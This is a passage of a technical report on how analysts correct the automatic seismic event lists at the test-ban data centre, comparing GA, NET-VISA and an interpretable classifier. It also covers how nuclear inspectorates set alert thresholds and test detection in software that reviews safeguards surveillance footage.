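| Added a detection by hand | 73,937 |
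| Moved the arrival time by more than 2 seconds | 72,875 |
| Attached an unused automatic detection to an event | 68,569 |
| Removed a detection from an event | 30,603 |

Analysts therefore renamed about 320 detections a day. These counts are more useful to a software developer than one overall error rate, because each kind of correction points to a different program. For example, wrong names come from the program that identifies phases, and wrongly attached detections come from GA.

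In the first pass, analysts review events that the software has already proposed, so they mostly deal with false alarms. They may also notice a strong signal that belongs to no event and build one around it. They then search the recordings for events missing from SEL3, a step they call scanning. One tool shows when each phase from a possible event should have reached each station, so that analysts can look for matching signals. Another lists candidate events from a newer program called NET-VISA. Analysts also look through recordings by eye, especially after a large earthquake, when hundreds of aftershocks overlap.

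During the review, analysts check the quality of the events they have saved. The last check, quality control, also covers inconsistencies across the list. Under the centre's processing scheme, the reviewed result is due about 48 hours after the event.

An event enters the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), the analysts' full list, if at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two hydroacoustic stations recorded it. It also enters the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), the finished product sent to states, if three primary stations recorded it and its weight is above 4.6. The weight adds up the usable measurements of time, direction and slowness, so an event with few or doubtful measurements does not qualify. From 2000 to 2024 the LEB contained 1,019,870 events, of which 815,005, about four in five, met the REB rule.

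The stricter rule limits analysts' workload. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the number of events to review rises steeply as the minimum size falls. The centre accepts that the reviewed bulletin will omit some real but poorly recorded events.

### Why the published error rates differ

Several teams have measured how much the analysts change, with results from 17 to 58 per cent. The highest figure comes from *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), which compared the first automatic list with the analysts' full list. The lowest comes from *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025), which studied how many events the search for missed events adds.

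| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Automatic events with no match in the full list | 587,407 events in SEL1, 2013–2023 | 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Events with an identification number that SEL3 lacks | All events in the full list, 2010–2022 | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | Events that match nothing in SEL3 when software compares the two lists | All events in the full list, 2010–2022 | 36% |
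| Ali and Alamneh | Events added by scanning | All events in the reviewed bulletin | about 17% |

The 58 per cent is the share of events proposed by the software that were false alarms. The other three figures are shares of the events accepted by analysts that the software had missed. Both rates can be high for the same list, and adding them would be meaningless because they are shares of different totals.

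The 58 per cent is the share of SEL1 events with no match in the full list, although Cohen and colleagues describe them as events that experts rejected. They counted a match only if the full list contained a single counterpart less than 5 degrees away (about 550 kilometres) and within 60 seconds, with matching signals from at least two stations. Analysts begin with SEL3, so GA may have dropped some of the unmatched events before any analyst saw them. Analysts may also have kept some events but moved them too far to match. The figure is therefore a good measure of how unreliable the first list is, but it overstates how many events analysts delete by hand.

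Wang and colleagues found 167,966 added events, about 36 a day, by looking for new identification numbers. An event keeps its number however much an analyst corrects it. The software comparison matches events by resemblance, so it can count an automatic event as new if an analyst has largely rebuilt it. This probably accounts for much of the gap between 27 and 36 per cent.

Ali and Alamneh's figure is lower mainly because they used the reviewed bulletin. Half of the events in Wang and colleagues' study had fewer than four contributing stations, and most were infrasound events, which need only two stations to enter the full list. Many of these can't meet the reviewed bulletin's rule. The study also puts the share of events that scanning adds at 17 to 21 per cent, so the 17 per cent isn't a fixed property of the software.

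None of these figures includes events that both the software and the analysts missed. The combined system's real miss rate must be above zero, but nobody can calculate it from the centre's own lists.

### An event that the software found and then lost

Most events that analysts add are small, with magnitudes around 3.5. Wang and colleagues examined a larger one, of magnitude 4.4, off the coast of Chile. It was a little stronger than North Korea's first nuclear test, which the centre measured at 4.1 in 2006.

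Eight seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station detected the Chilean event. The Global Association (GA) software built the event from three or four primary stations for SEL1, the first automatic event list, and gave it a magnitude of 3.8. The software left the event out of the later lists, SEL2 and SEL3, although it had more data by then. An analyst restored the event, and it met the rule for inclusion in the reviewed bulletin.

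The detectors had picked up the signal at the eight stations, but the phase-naming program had named it correctly at only one, and GA uses those names to judge whether signals come from the same event. The nearest stations were also of limited help, because the waves there began gradually and were hard to separate from the background noise. Wang and colleagues used 4,845 earlier events in the area to estimate each station's chance of detecting an event. A station in Siberia had a chance of more than 60 per cent, higher than that of the closest station, in Argentina.

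They then checked how often the software recognised Pn, a wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle. At the station near La Paz, in Bolivia, analysts had labelled 1,913 signals from the area as Pn, and the software only 130, or about 7 per cent. The shares at two Argentine stations were 63 and 69 per cent. An engineer can look for the cause of such a fault at one station, but wouldn't know where to start if told only that GA missed a quarter of all events.

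To guard against the loss between SEL1 and SEL3, software could also show analysts every event that was in an earlier list and later disappeared. Most of these events would probably be false, since most events in SEL1 are, but each would give the analyst a definite place and time to check.

### How NET-VISA decides that an event happened

In 2009 the centre began looking for a better way to build events. It held a workshop with machine-learning researchers that March, and a poster at its scientific conference in June set out the idea for NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis). NET-VISA uses the same detections as GA and produces the same kind of list, but chooses events by estimating probabilities.

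It starts from the detections rather than a grid of places. It treats each one as a possible P wave, the fastest kind of seismic wave, and proposes an event that could have sent it. Then it alternates between two kinds of improvement. It reassigns detections to whichever event explains them best, and it tries 100 random variations of each event's place, depth, time and magnitude, keeping the best. Finally it discards events with a score below one. The score is a ratio:

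score = probability that the event happened and produced these signals ÷ probability that there was no event and the signals were noise or echoes.

Suppose that three stations each recorded a signal that was 50 times as likely to come from the proposed event as from noise. Together they favour the event by 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000 to one. If the chance of an event at that place and time was one in 10,000 to begin with, the score is about 12.5 and the program keeps the event. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the evidence from stations that recorded nothing.)

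The program must calculate how likely each signal is, and much of the data for this comes from the analysts' full list. For each station and phase, it measures how far real arrivals have differed from the predicted time, direction and slowness. If a station's arrivals usually come within a second of the prediction, its data are strong evidence for an event when they match the prediction and against it when they don't. NET-VISA also estimates how likely a station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance. The physics of wave travel is largely the same as in GA.

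In its first years of use, NET-VISA relearned these patterns every week from the latest 60 days of the full list. Its developers chose 60 days by testing several periods and counting one missed event as ten times as bad as one false alarm, because a miss is harder to correct at this early stage.

Earthquakes cluster in known zones, so the program's score also depends on how common they are at the proposed location, based on a ten-year catalogue. In the invented example, if events were a hundred times rarer at the location, the score would fall to 0.125 and the program would discard the event on the same evidence. This could be a serious fault in test-ban monitoring, because a state might test where earthquakes almost never occur. The developers therefore gave every place on Earth some chance of an event.

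NET-VISA gave North Korea's 2013 nuclear test a score of 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and the test's location contributed only −12.7. Across all the events that NET-VISA built from that year's data, the location term ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. This is reassuring for a test that many stations recorded. But a weak explosion recorded at three or four stations would have a much lower score, and a difference of up to 19 points in the location term could decide whether the program kept it.

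### From a trial to the main list

The centre didn't replace GA straight away. In an early trial, analysts reviewed 27 hours of NET-VISA's events. Staff then ran the program on all the data for 2013. NET-VISA produced 62,487 events and GA 54,327, compared with 42,782 in the analysts' full list. NET-VISA found more of the events in the reviewed bulletin than GA did, and a larger share of its events matched events in that bulletin.

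Two analysts then tested a button that showed events NET-VISA had found but GA hadn't. In the first trial, they used it on days for which colleagues had already finished the full list. In the second, staff removed the events that analysts had found by scanning, to see how many NET-VISA would recover.

| Trial | Candidates shown | Real events | Met the reviewed bulletin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, list already complete | 116 | 42 | 6 |
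| 5 days, scanned events removed | 177 | 75 | 33 |

The first trial is more striking because all 42 events were missing from a list that analysts considered finished. But the analysts had to open nearly three candidates for each real event.

In July 2017 the centre began parallel running (operating a new tool beside the old procedure and comparing the results). Two analysts tried the button in normal operations. All analysts began using it in January 2018, after they had finished with SEL3. In June the program began taking in data from all the seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations.

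Over the 13 months from July 2018, NET-VISA's list contained 86 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, while GA's list, SEL3, contained 70 per cent. About 53 per cent of NET-VISA's events had no counterpart in the bulletin, compared with 56 per cent of SEL3's. But NET-VISA's list was about 16 per cent longer, so analysts would have had slightly more unmatched events to deal with. The case for NET-VISA therefore depends much more on its missing fewer events than on any reduction in false alarms.

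The difference between the two programs varied widely by region. In the eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA built 3,188 events and GA built 1,478. One auxiliary station on Crete contributed 5,050 signals to NET-VISA's events and only 331 to GA's. Analysts confirmed that at least some of the extra events were real, but the centre couldn't say with confidence why the programs differed so much there. Anyone replacing a tool would want to investigate such a difference first.

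Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared the analysts' output in the 1,200 days after the button's introduction with two earlier periods of the same length. The full list grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9 per cent. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as better stations or more experienced analysts. However, the number of events in SEL3 fell slightly over the later period, so an increase in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation. Ali and colleagues recommended that analysts review NET-VISA's list first.

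Some experts worried that an error in one week's retraining could disrupt operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes the developers' response, a version that learns from about ten years of data and then stays fixed. In a test on about eight weeks of data, the share of the full list that NET-VISA recovered rose from 77 to 78 per cent. A combined error measure, which again gave misses about ten times the weight of false alarms, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. Gains this small could disappear in a test on a different eight weeks. Stability is the better reason for the change, because staff can test a fixed version once and know that it will still be running next month.

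In 2025 Working Group B, the committee in which the treaty's signatories oversee verification, approved the ten-year version as the new starting point for analysts. According to CTBTO, the committee's waveform experts first reviewed six presentations on the plan. The committee also agreed that authorised users in member states should receive NET-VISA's list. The annual report, published in June 2026, records the approval but gives no date for the switch. Approval came 16 years after the first proposal, and NET-VISA ran alongside GA for eight of those years.

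### Learning from analysts, including their mistakes

NET-VISA could be trained because analysts had already corrected hundreds of thousands of events. But a program trained on the events analysts accepted may also miss the kinds of events they missed.

There is direct evidence that the analysts' lists omit some events. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, looked for missed aftershocks of a very large earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012. They used waveform cross-correlation to search for signals with nearly the same shape as the recordings of 16 known aftershocks. Events close together produce similar waves at the same station, so the method can detect signals too weak for an ordinary detector.

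The search produced 2,763 possible events with no match among the roughly 1,200 aftershocks in the reviewed bulletin. Many were probably false, since echoes from the sea surface can look like new arrivals. The centre's analysts had time to check only about a tenth of the 2,763. But five of the missing events, all from the first 24 hours, were recorded at all seven stations in the study, and the largest had a magnitude of 4.95. Bobrov and colleagues warned that a state could exploit such omissions by testing during a large aftershock sequence.

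Bobrov and colleagues had found similar gaps elsewhere. After an earthquake in China, analysts checked 45 of the 115 new candidates and confirmed 36. For a small North Atlantic sequence, the method added 26 events to the 38 in the bulletin. The researchers estimated from such results that the bulletin missed between 50 and 70 per cent of events worldwide. The individual missed events are more persuasive than this estimate, which is a large extrapolation from a few aftershock sequences, made by people promoting their own method. The estimate also predates the centre's introduction of NET-VISA.

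These gaps can affect NET-VISA, which estimates a station's chance of detecting an event from events in the full list. An event only enters that list if enough stations detected it, so the estimates may be too high for weak events. Cohen and colleagues found this tendency in their own station models, which they had also trained on the full list. If the estimates are too high, the program will be too likely to reject a real event that only a few stations recorded.

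GA also influenced which events were chosen. Analysts spent years correcting its list and searched for additions in the time left over, so the events they accepted include more of the kind GA finds easily. Training on ten years of data reduces the effect of one bad week, but it does not remove a habit that lasted the whole decade. Nearly all the training events are earthquakes. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 are the only known nuclear tests since 1998, and they are far too few to train a program to recognize a concealed explosion.

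Testing a program against the analysts' list can hide the analysts' omissions. A program that reproduced the list exactly, omissions included, would get a perfect score. When NET-VISA finds a real event that the analysts missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. In the first trial of the button, 36 per cent of the candidates that would have counted as errors turned out to be real.

The centre has some protection against NET-VISA simply copying the analysts. The program takes its travel times from physics and its earthquake zones from an outside catalogue, so it doesn't learn everything from them. Staff also tested it on earthquakes from 2013 that other networks had located to within 5 kilometres. Of these, 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's list and 8 only in the analysts' full list. A longer automatic list is more likely to match an earthquake by chance, but the result would still be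 hard to explain if the program had only copied the analysts.

Replacing GA with NET-VISA may remove another protection. When analysts reviewed GA's list and then checked what NET-VISA added, each program could catch some events the other missed. If NET-VISA supplies both the main list and the suggestions for missed events, the second search will add little. The centre could keep GA as the second program, or use cross-correlation, which depends on the shape of a signal and so makes different mistakes. Analysts should also continue to search some recordings before seeing any program's suggestions, and developers should record which events came from that search.

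### Turning an analyst's check into a classifier

An analyst who doubts an automatic event often looks at the stations that recorded nothing. If a sensitive station close to the supposed earthquake was working normally but detected nothing, the earthquake probably didn't happen. GA doesn't use this evidence when it forms an event, because it considers only the stations with detections. Kvaerna (2011) had already begun using stations' detection probabilities to check GA's events. Cohen and colleagues built the idea into a classifier, a program that sorts events into valid and false, and designed it so that an analyst can see the reasons for each classification.

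They first modelled what a real event should look like at each of 45 primary stations. For an event of a given place, depth and magnitude, the model estimates the chance that the station detects it, when the wave should arrive and how strong it should be. The method then measures how well an automatic event fits this model. If station *s* has a probability *p*ₛ of detecting the event, the fit has three parts:

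- for stations that detected the event, the sum of log *p*ₛ;
- for working stations that didn't, the sum of log(1 − *p*ₛ);
- for the signals themselves, the log probability of the recorded arrival times and strengths.

A station that had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the event but did not contributes log 0.05, or about −3.0. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, it contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1. The first non-detection therefore counts about thirty times as much as the second. Cohen and colleagues divide each part by the number of stations involved so that they can compare events with different numbers of stations.

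These measures go into a logistic regression, along with the event's magnitude and depth and the numbers of stations. This standard formula gives each input a weight and turns the total into a probability. If an event scored badly because of the quiet stations rather than the arrival times, for example, an analyst can see this and check those stations' recordings.

The team left location out of the final formula because a state could have exploited a filter that was stricter in some places. Including location would probably have improved the predictions, since GA makes more mistakes in some regions than in others. Location still affects the result indirectly, because it determines which stations should have detected the event.

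Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on data up to the end of October 2022 and tested it on the 61,658 SEL1 events of the following year. They set each version to keep 95 per cent of the valid events and counted how many false ones it rejected. They also tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees and usually predicts better but is much harder to interpret.

| Method | Information used | False events rejected |
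|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Magnitude, depth and station counts | 30% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus fit of arrival times and strengths | 35% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus fit of detecting and quiet stations | 59% |
| Random forest | Which stations were working and which detected the event | 64% |
| Random forest | All of the above | 72% |

Arrival times help little because GA has already chosen signals whose times roughly agree. Adding information about which stations did and didn't detect the event raises the rejection rate from 35 to 59 per cent. The readable formula still rejects fewer false events than the best random forest, so a verifier who insists on readability will need more of the analysts' time.

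In a separate simulation, the readable formula beat a random forest that used only the raw data, and its advantage was greatest with few training examples. That would suit most verifiers, but the simulation gave the formula a correct model of how real events behave, and verifiers don't have such a model.

If false events were as common in the test year as in the whole dataset, SEL1 contained about 99 false events and 70 valid ones a day. The readable formula would have removed about 58 of the false events each day, but also three or four valid ones, or nearly 1,300 valid events a year. Some of these might reappear in SEL3 or be found in the analysts' search, but deleting them automatically would be hard to justify because one of them could be a nuclear test.

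A stricter setting would lose fewer valid events. For an earlier poster, *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks and other classifiers on similar data. They reported catching 45 per cent of the false events while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the valid ones. The share of false events caught rose to 59 per cent when 2.5 per cent of valid events were wrongly flagged, 72 per cent at 5 per cent and 82 per cent at 10 per cent.

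The score may be more useful for ordering the analysts' work than for deleting events. Many of the valid events with low scores had something wrong with their data. In one example, two stations appeared to have recorded nothing, but the event's score rose sharply after the analyst found their signals and attached them to it. Analysts can therefore use low scores to find events to repair as well as events to reject. The team's companion paper, *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, suggests using the classifier to support analysts.

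The classifier's training has the same weakness as NET-VISA's, because a real event that analysts wrongly left out counts as false. The classifier was also trained to recognise GA's mistakes, so the centre will have to retrain and retest it before using it on NET-VISA's events. The benefit may well be smaller, because NET-VISA already accounts for how likely each station is to detect an event and so should make fewer of the mistakes that can be identified from stations that recorded no signal.

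## Setting the alert threshold for surveillance footage

The alert threshold determines how many hours inspectors spend reviewing surveillance footage from nuclear plants and how many movements of nuclear material they never see. If the software raises no alert on an image, probably nobody will ever open it. Analysts at the test-ban data centre correct the software's list of events and then search the recordings for any it left out, but inspectors can't do the same because they would have to look through nearly all the footage.

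### How inspectors review footage

The IAEA uses cameras in place of inspectors during long operations. Refuelling a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, can take weeks, and the agency records such work with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. It receives some of the data in real time, and inspectors review the rest at the plant.

Much of the review concerns spent fuel. A crane lifts a cask, a heavy shielded container, out of the storage pool, and a vehicle takes it to dry storage. The inspector checks that the operator declared the movement and that the cask went where it was supposed to. Most cask movements on camera are therefore routine, and an alert on one is not a sign of wrongdoing.

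At some plants, an inspector needs several working days to review one month of surveillance footage (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*). *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity* (Smith, Hannasch and colleagues, 2021) calls the work "mundane and tedious" and adds that inspectorates have a low tolerance for misses.

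For years, inspectors' main aid in reviewing footage was a program that detects changes in a chosen area. The inspector outlines the area, such as the edge of the pool, and the program marks each image in which it looks different. Versino (2014), in *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, noted that this can work well for regular processes, but that the inspector has to know the process to draw the outline properly. A cask that leaves by an unexpected route may never cross the outlined area. Versino's alternative, VideoZoom, detected changes across the whole image and summarised them in four layers, so that an inspector could zoom in on anything suspicious and skip the rest. IAEA inspectors tried it on a set of test reviews with promising results.

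The inspectorates used one review program, GARS, for more than two decades. Its successor, NGSR, synchronizes footage from several cameras so an inspector can follow a cask from one camera to the next. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) reported that IAEA inspectors who tested the program expected to finish reviews much faster. NGSR also detects motion better than GARS did, but a motion detector responds to a passing worker as well as to a cask.

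### Training software to recognise casks

The IAEA and two American laboratories trained a neural network to find spent-fuel casks, as a more specific alternative to detecting motion. They labelled 2,384 images by hand from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities and used about 1,900 for training. The network scored a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent on 475 other images. Networks trained on fewer images did nearly as well.

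Mean average precision is a poor guide to setting a threshold. To calculate it, developers try every possible threshold, plot precision (the share of alerts that are real) against the share of casks found, and measure the area under the curve. An inspector therefore can't tell from a score of 92.9 per cent what share of casks the network would find at the threshold they use. Precision would also be much lower in use, because the team chose images that contained casks. The team picked the test images at random, and if these came from the same cameras as the training images, the test is weak evidence of how well the network would work at a sixth plant.

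Waiting for software to process footage can also waste an inspector's time. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues proposed running the networks as footage arrives at headquarters, so that results are ready when a review starts. The IAEA later built such a system for CANDU reactors, where reviewing the transfer of casks from pools to dry storage is especially laborious. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (2024), Thomas, Pollack and colleagues explain that dedicated servers process the footage and NGSR shows the flagged movements. The program can also fill in a report template with the activities found, which inspectors then interpret. In tests, the system was far more accurate than motion detection.

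### The Commission's model trainer

A network trained at one plant may fail at another, where the casks, cranes and lighting differ. Inspectorates can't pay outsiders to label footage from each plant, as many AI developers do, because the footage is too sensitive. Researchers at the European Commission have tried two ways to reduce the labelling. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, combined computer-generated images with a few real ones and got encouraging results in a laboratory. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, proposed letting inspectors label images and train the software while they review.

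That proposal led to the Next Generation Model Trainer, which inspectors can use without being machine-learning specialists. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Each model has two parts. A large vision model, already trained on other images, converts each image into a list of numbers that summarises what it shows. A small classifier then uses those numbers to detect the activity the inspector wants to find. Only the classifier needs training for each camera, so a few labelled images can be enough.

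Two techniques reduce the labelling further. In active learning, the program chooses which images the inspector labels next, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. In label propagation, it copies a label to similar images, so an inspector who labels one image of an empty hall need not label the next hundred. Both techniques make the labelled images less reliable for testing, because difficult images are not a fair sample of the footage and one wrong label can spread to many images. Inspectors should therefore test each model on separate footage that was not used to train it, preferably from a later month.

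*The JRC explains* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the tool reduced the events for close review over six months from 700 to 11, or by 98 per cent. This is the best public figure for the savings. Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, is now rolling the tool out across the Union. Inspectors train the models quickly on limited data, then test them at length.

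Cutting the number of events by 98 per cent saves less than 98 per cent of review time, because inspectors dismiss an empty event faster than they check a real one. Suppose an empty event takes ten seconds and a real one five minutes. If the model cut 700 events to 11, and only those 11 were real, review time would fall from about 2 hours 50 minutes to 55 minutes, a saving of about two-thirds. The time inspectors spent training and testing the model would reduce that saving.

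The centre also says that the tool still finds everything that matters. The reduction from 700 events to 11 doesn't prove this, since a broken program that discarded events at random could produce the same reduction. To check the claim, somebody has to review the other 689 events as well. Even if inspectors found that the tool had missed nothing, 11 real events would be too few to measure the detection rate precisely. A program that finds 11 out of 11 could have a true detection rate as low as 76 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

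Inspectors who both train and test a model can also pass on their blind spots. An inspector who doesn't think of a covered trailer as a way to move fuel won't label one for training or look for one in the test. A colleague who had no part in the training should choose some of the test cases.

### Searching by description and looking for the unusual

*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) uses multimodal foundation models to avoid training a new model for each camera. Developers train these models on huge collections of images and text. The models convert images and written descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that the program can compare. An inspector might type "a cask hanging from a crane", and the program would rank images by how closely their embeddings match the description's. A person then adjudicates the results.

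A team from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tried its tools at a training exercise where participants recorded images resembling safeguards footage. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with text. This suggests inspectors would be willing to use such a tool, but measuring how many hours it saves or how many casks it misses would require a timed comparison on footage with known events.

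A text search also makes the threshold harder to set. The similarity score depends on the wording, so a threshold that works for "a cask on a lorry" may be far too strict for "a covered object on a trailer". An inspectorate that uses text searches for routine review should keep the wording of each description constant and test each one separately, as it would test a trained model.

Classifiers and text searches both need somebody to say in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues tried to find activity that nobody had listed by training a network on footage of normal activity to predict the next video frame from the previous ones. The network predicts poorly when something unusual happens, so the difference between the predicted and actual frames serves as a score for how unusual the activity is.

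In a test at Sandia National Laboratories, staff moved a container into and out of a floor vault in front of two safeguards cameras. The network had learned from images of containers leaving the vault, so it counted a container entering by the same path as unusual. A motion detector would flag movement in either direction. The network's score for unusual movement helped show when and where it happened, but the test video contained only seven movements, and the network had trained on some of the images. In an ordinary plant, a new lamp or a rare repair would also be unusual, so inspectors would probably have to check many harmless alerts.

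### A worked example

An invented example shows the trade-off in changing the threshold for any of these tools. Of a million images, 100 are of interest. An inspector takes 30 seconds to check each alert and recognises every image of interest that the software marks.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images of interest that raise an alert | 95% | 99% |
| Other images that raise an alert | 1% | 5% |
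| Images of interest found | 95 | 99 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Alerts to check | 10,094 | 50,094 |
| Hours of checking | 84 | 417 |

At the higher threshold, each image found takes about 53 minutes of checking. Lowering the threshold adds 40,000 alerts, which take 333 hours to check and lead to four more finds, or about 83 hours per extra find. Inspectors would spend the same time per find without software, since opening all million images to find the 100 would take 8,333 hours. The average at the lower threshold is a little over four hours per find, but this doesn't show how little the additional work achieves.

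The example counts images, but inspectors need to detect events. A cask that crosses a hall may appear in ten images, and the software needs to flag only one of them. If each image had an independent 95 per cent chance of raising an alert, the software would almost never miss all ten. In practice the errors are linked, because a tarpaulin that hides the cask in one image also hides it in the next. Inspectors should therefore measure detection by event. Whatever the threshold, the software cannot detect a movement that happened between two images.

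### The general rule

Whether four more finds justify 333 hours depends on the cost of a miss. Let *m* be the cost of missing an image of interest and *c* the cost of checking an alert, both in hours. As before, *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of images of interest that raise an alert and *f* the share of other images that do. The expected cost per image is

*mb*(1 − *h*) + *c*[*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

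The first part is the cost of misses and the second is the cost of checking. Lowering the threshold raises *h* by some amount Δ*h* and *f* by Δ*f*. This saves *mb*Δ*h* in misses and adds *c*[*b*Δ*h* + (1 − *b*)Δ*f*] in checking, so it is worthwhile when

*m* > *c* × [*b*Δ*h* + (1 − *b*)Δ*f*] / (*b*Δ*h*).

The fraction on the right is the number of extra alerts for each extra find. In the example it is 10,000, and checking 10,000 alerts at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. The lower threshold is therefore better if avoiding one miss is worth more than 83 hours of an inspector's time.

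By the same rule, an inspector should open a single image if the chance that it is of interest exceeds *c*/*m*. If a miss is as bad as losing 500 hours of work, or the time needed for 60,000 checks, that threshold is one in 60,000. The program's score usually won't be a true probability, so developers have to work out from test footage how often images with a given score are of interest.

A threshold between the two may be better than either. Suppose that an intermediate setting finds 98 per cent of the images of interest and raises false alarms on 2.5 per cent of the rest. Moving there from the higher threshold takes 42 hours for each of three extra finds. Moving on to the lower threshold takes another 208 hours for just one more. An inspectorate willing to spend up to 100 hours per find should stop at the intermediate setting, even though the average across all four extra finds, 83 hours,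 is within that limit.

The base rate matters as much as the seriousness of a miss. If only 10 of the million images were of interest, each extra find at the lower threshold would take about 833 hours instead of 83. A vendor's recommended threshold, chosen on test footage full of casks, could be far too low for routine use. But a rare event may also be very serious. Two spent fuel assemblies from a typical light-water reactor contain roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If an undeclared removal is a thousand times rarer than a routine transfer and a thousand times as serious to miss, the two justify the same amount of checking.

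Inspectorates can count routine transfers, but they don't know the base rate of diversion and can't convincingly quantify the harm of missing one. They can still use the rule in reverse, starting with a threshold and working out the judgment it implies. An inspectorate that keeps the higher threshold in the example has decided, perhaps without noticing, that detecting one more diversion is not worth 83 hours. Its managers can then consider whether they would defend that decision after a diversion.

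The rule also helps them divide analyst hours between cameras. If an extra find takes 20 hours at one camera and 200 at another that covers equally sensitive material, they should lower the first camera's threshold and raise the second's. A camera over a spent-fuel pool should have a lower threshold than one in a corridor, as long as fuel can't leave through the corridor unseen.

### Why random checks of discarded images say little

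An inspector might open a random sample of the discarded images to find out what the software misses. In the example, the higher threshold discards 989,906 images, including five of interest. Suppose the inspector opens 3,000 of them, which takes 25 hours, and finds nothing of interest.

Even if an inspector finds nothing of interest in a sample of 3,000 discarded images, the software may have missed most of the images that matter. If a share *p* of the discarded images were of interest, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher. Dividing three by the number of images checked gives roughly the same limit. But 0.1 per cent of the 989,906 discarded images is about 990. Since the software found 95, the sample can't rule out that it missed 990 and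 caught fewer than one in ten.

Even if the software had missed all 100 images of interest, a sample of 3,000 discarded images would have only about a one in four chance of including any of them. If it had missed five, the chance would be 1.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, the inspector would need to open about 446,000 discarded images, which would take 3,700 hours and remove most of the software's benefit.

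Random checks can reveal a gross fault, such as a model that discards every image taken at night, if the fault affects many images that inspectors would want to see.

### Sampling near the threshold and seeded tests

An inspector can find more misses by checking images that scored just below the threshold. In the example, four of the five misses lie among the 40,000 images between the higher and lower thresholds. A random sample of 3,000 from that band would have about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 1.5 per cent for a sample drawn from all the discards. If the inspector keeps finding images of interest there, the threshold is probably too high.

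This method can't find the fifth miss, which has a very low score. Such misses may be the most important, because a state that wants to move fuel unseen will try to make the scene look ordinary. The inspector could choose part of the sample with a different kind of program, such as one that scores images for unusual activity, and open the discarded images that score high. A covered trailer might get a very low score from the cask classifier but still be rare in that hall.

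Seeded tests measure the detection rate directly, because staff know which items the software should flag. If it flags all of 59 independent test events, they can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of events of that kind. To show a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 test events without a miss. These numbers don't depend on how often such events occur in real footage, so a few hundred test events can establish more about detection than hundreds of thousands of random checks.

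Staff can also use the results to estimate how many real images of interest the software missed. If it finds 95 per cent of the planted test images and 95 real ones, there were probably about 100 real ones and it missed about five. If inspectors don't know which images are planted, staff can also estimate how often inspectors overlook what the software has flagged.

But the estimate holds only if the seeded events resemble real ones. Fifty-nine images of an uncovered cask in good light don't measure how well the software detects a covered one at night, and 59 frames from one movement count as only one test event. Staging realistic movements takes time and the operator's help, as Sandia's container test did, and an operator who helps will know what the inspectors are testing for. Inserting old or artificial images is easier, but the software may react to signs of editing. Staff also need a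 protected record of every seeded event so that nobody reports a staged movement as a real one.

Inspectors should combine these methods, using seeded tests to measure detection, spending most of their checking time on footage that scores just below the threshold, and checking a small random sample of the rest. They should repeat the seeded tests whenever somebody moves a camera or changes the lighting, because the same threshold may then catch fewer casks. They should also investigate sudden falls in the number of alerts as carefully as sudden rises.

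### When there are more alerts than hours

Suppose that the inspectors in the example choose the lower threshold, which requires 417 hours of checking, but have only 100 hours. They should start by grouping alerts into events, which saves time without raising the threshold. A cask that crosses a hall may raise alerts on 20 consecutive images, and an inspector can usually judge them together. However, an inspector who opens only one image from a group could miss a second cask, so the program should show at least the first, last and highest-scoring images.

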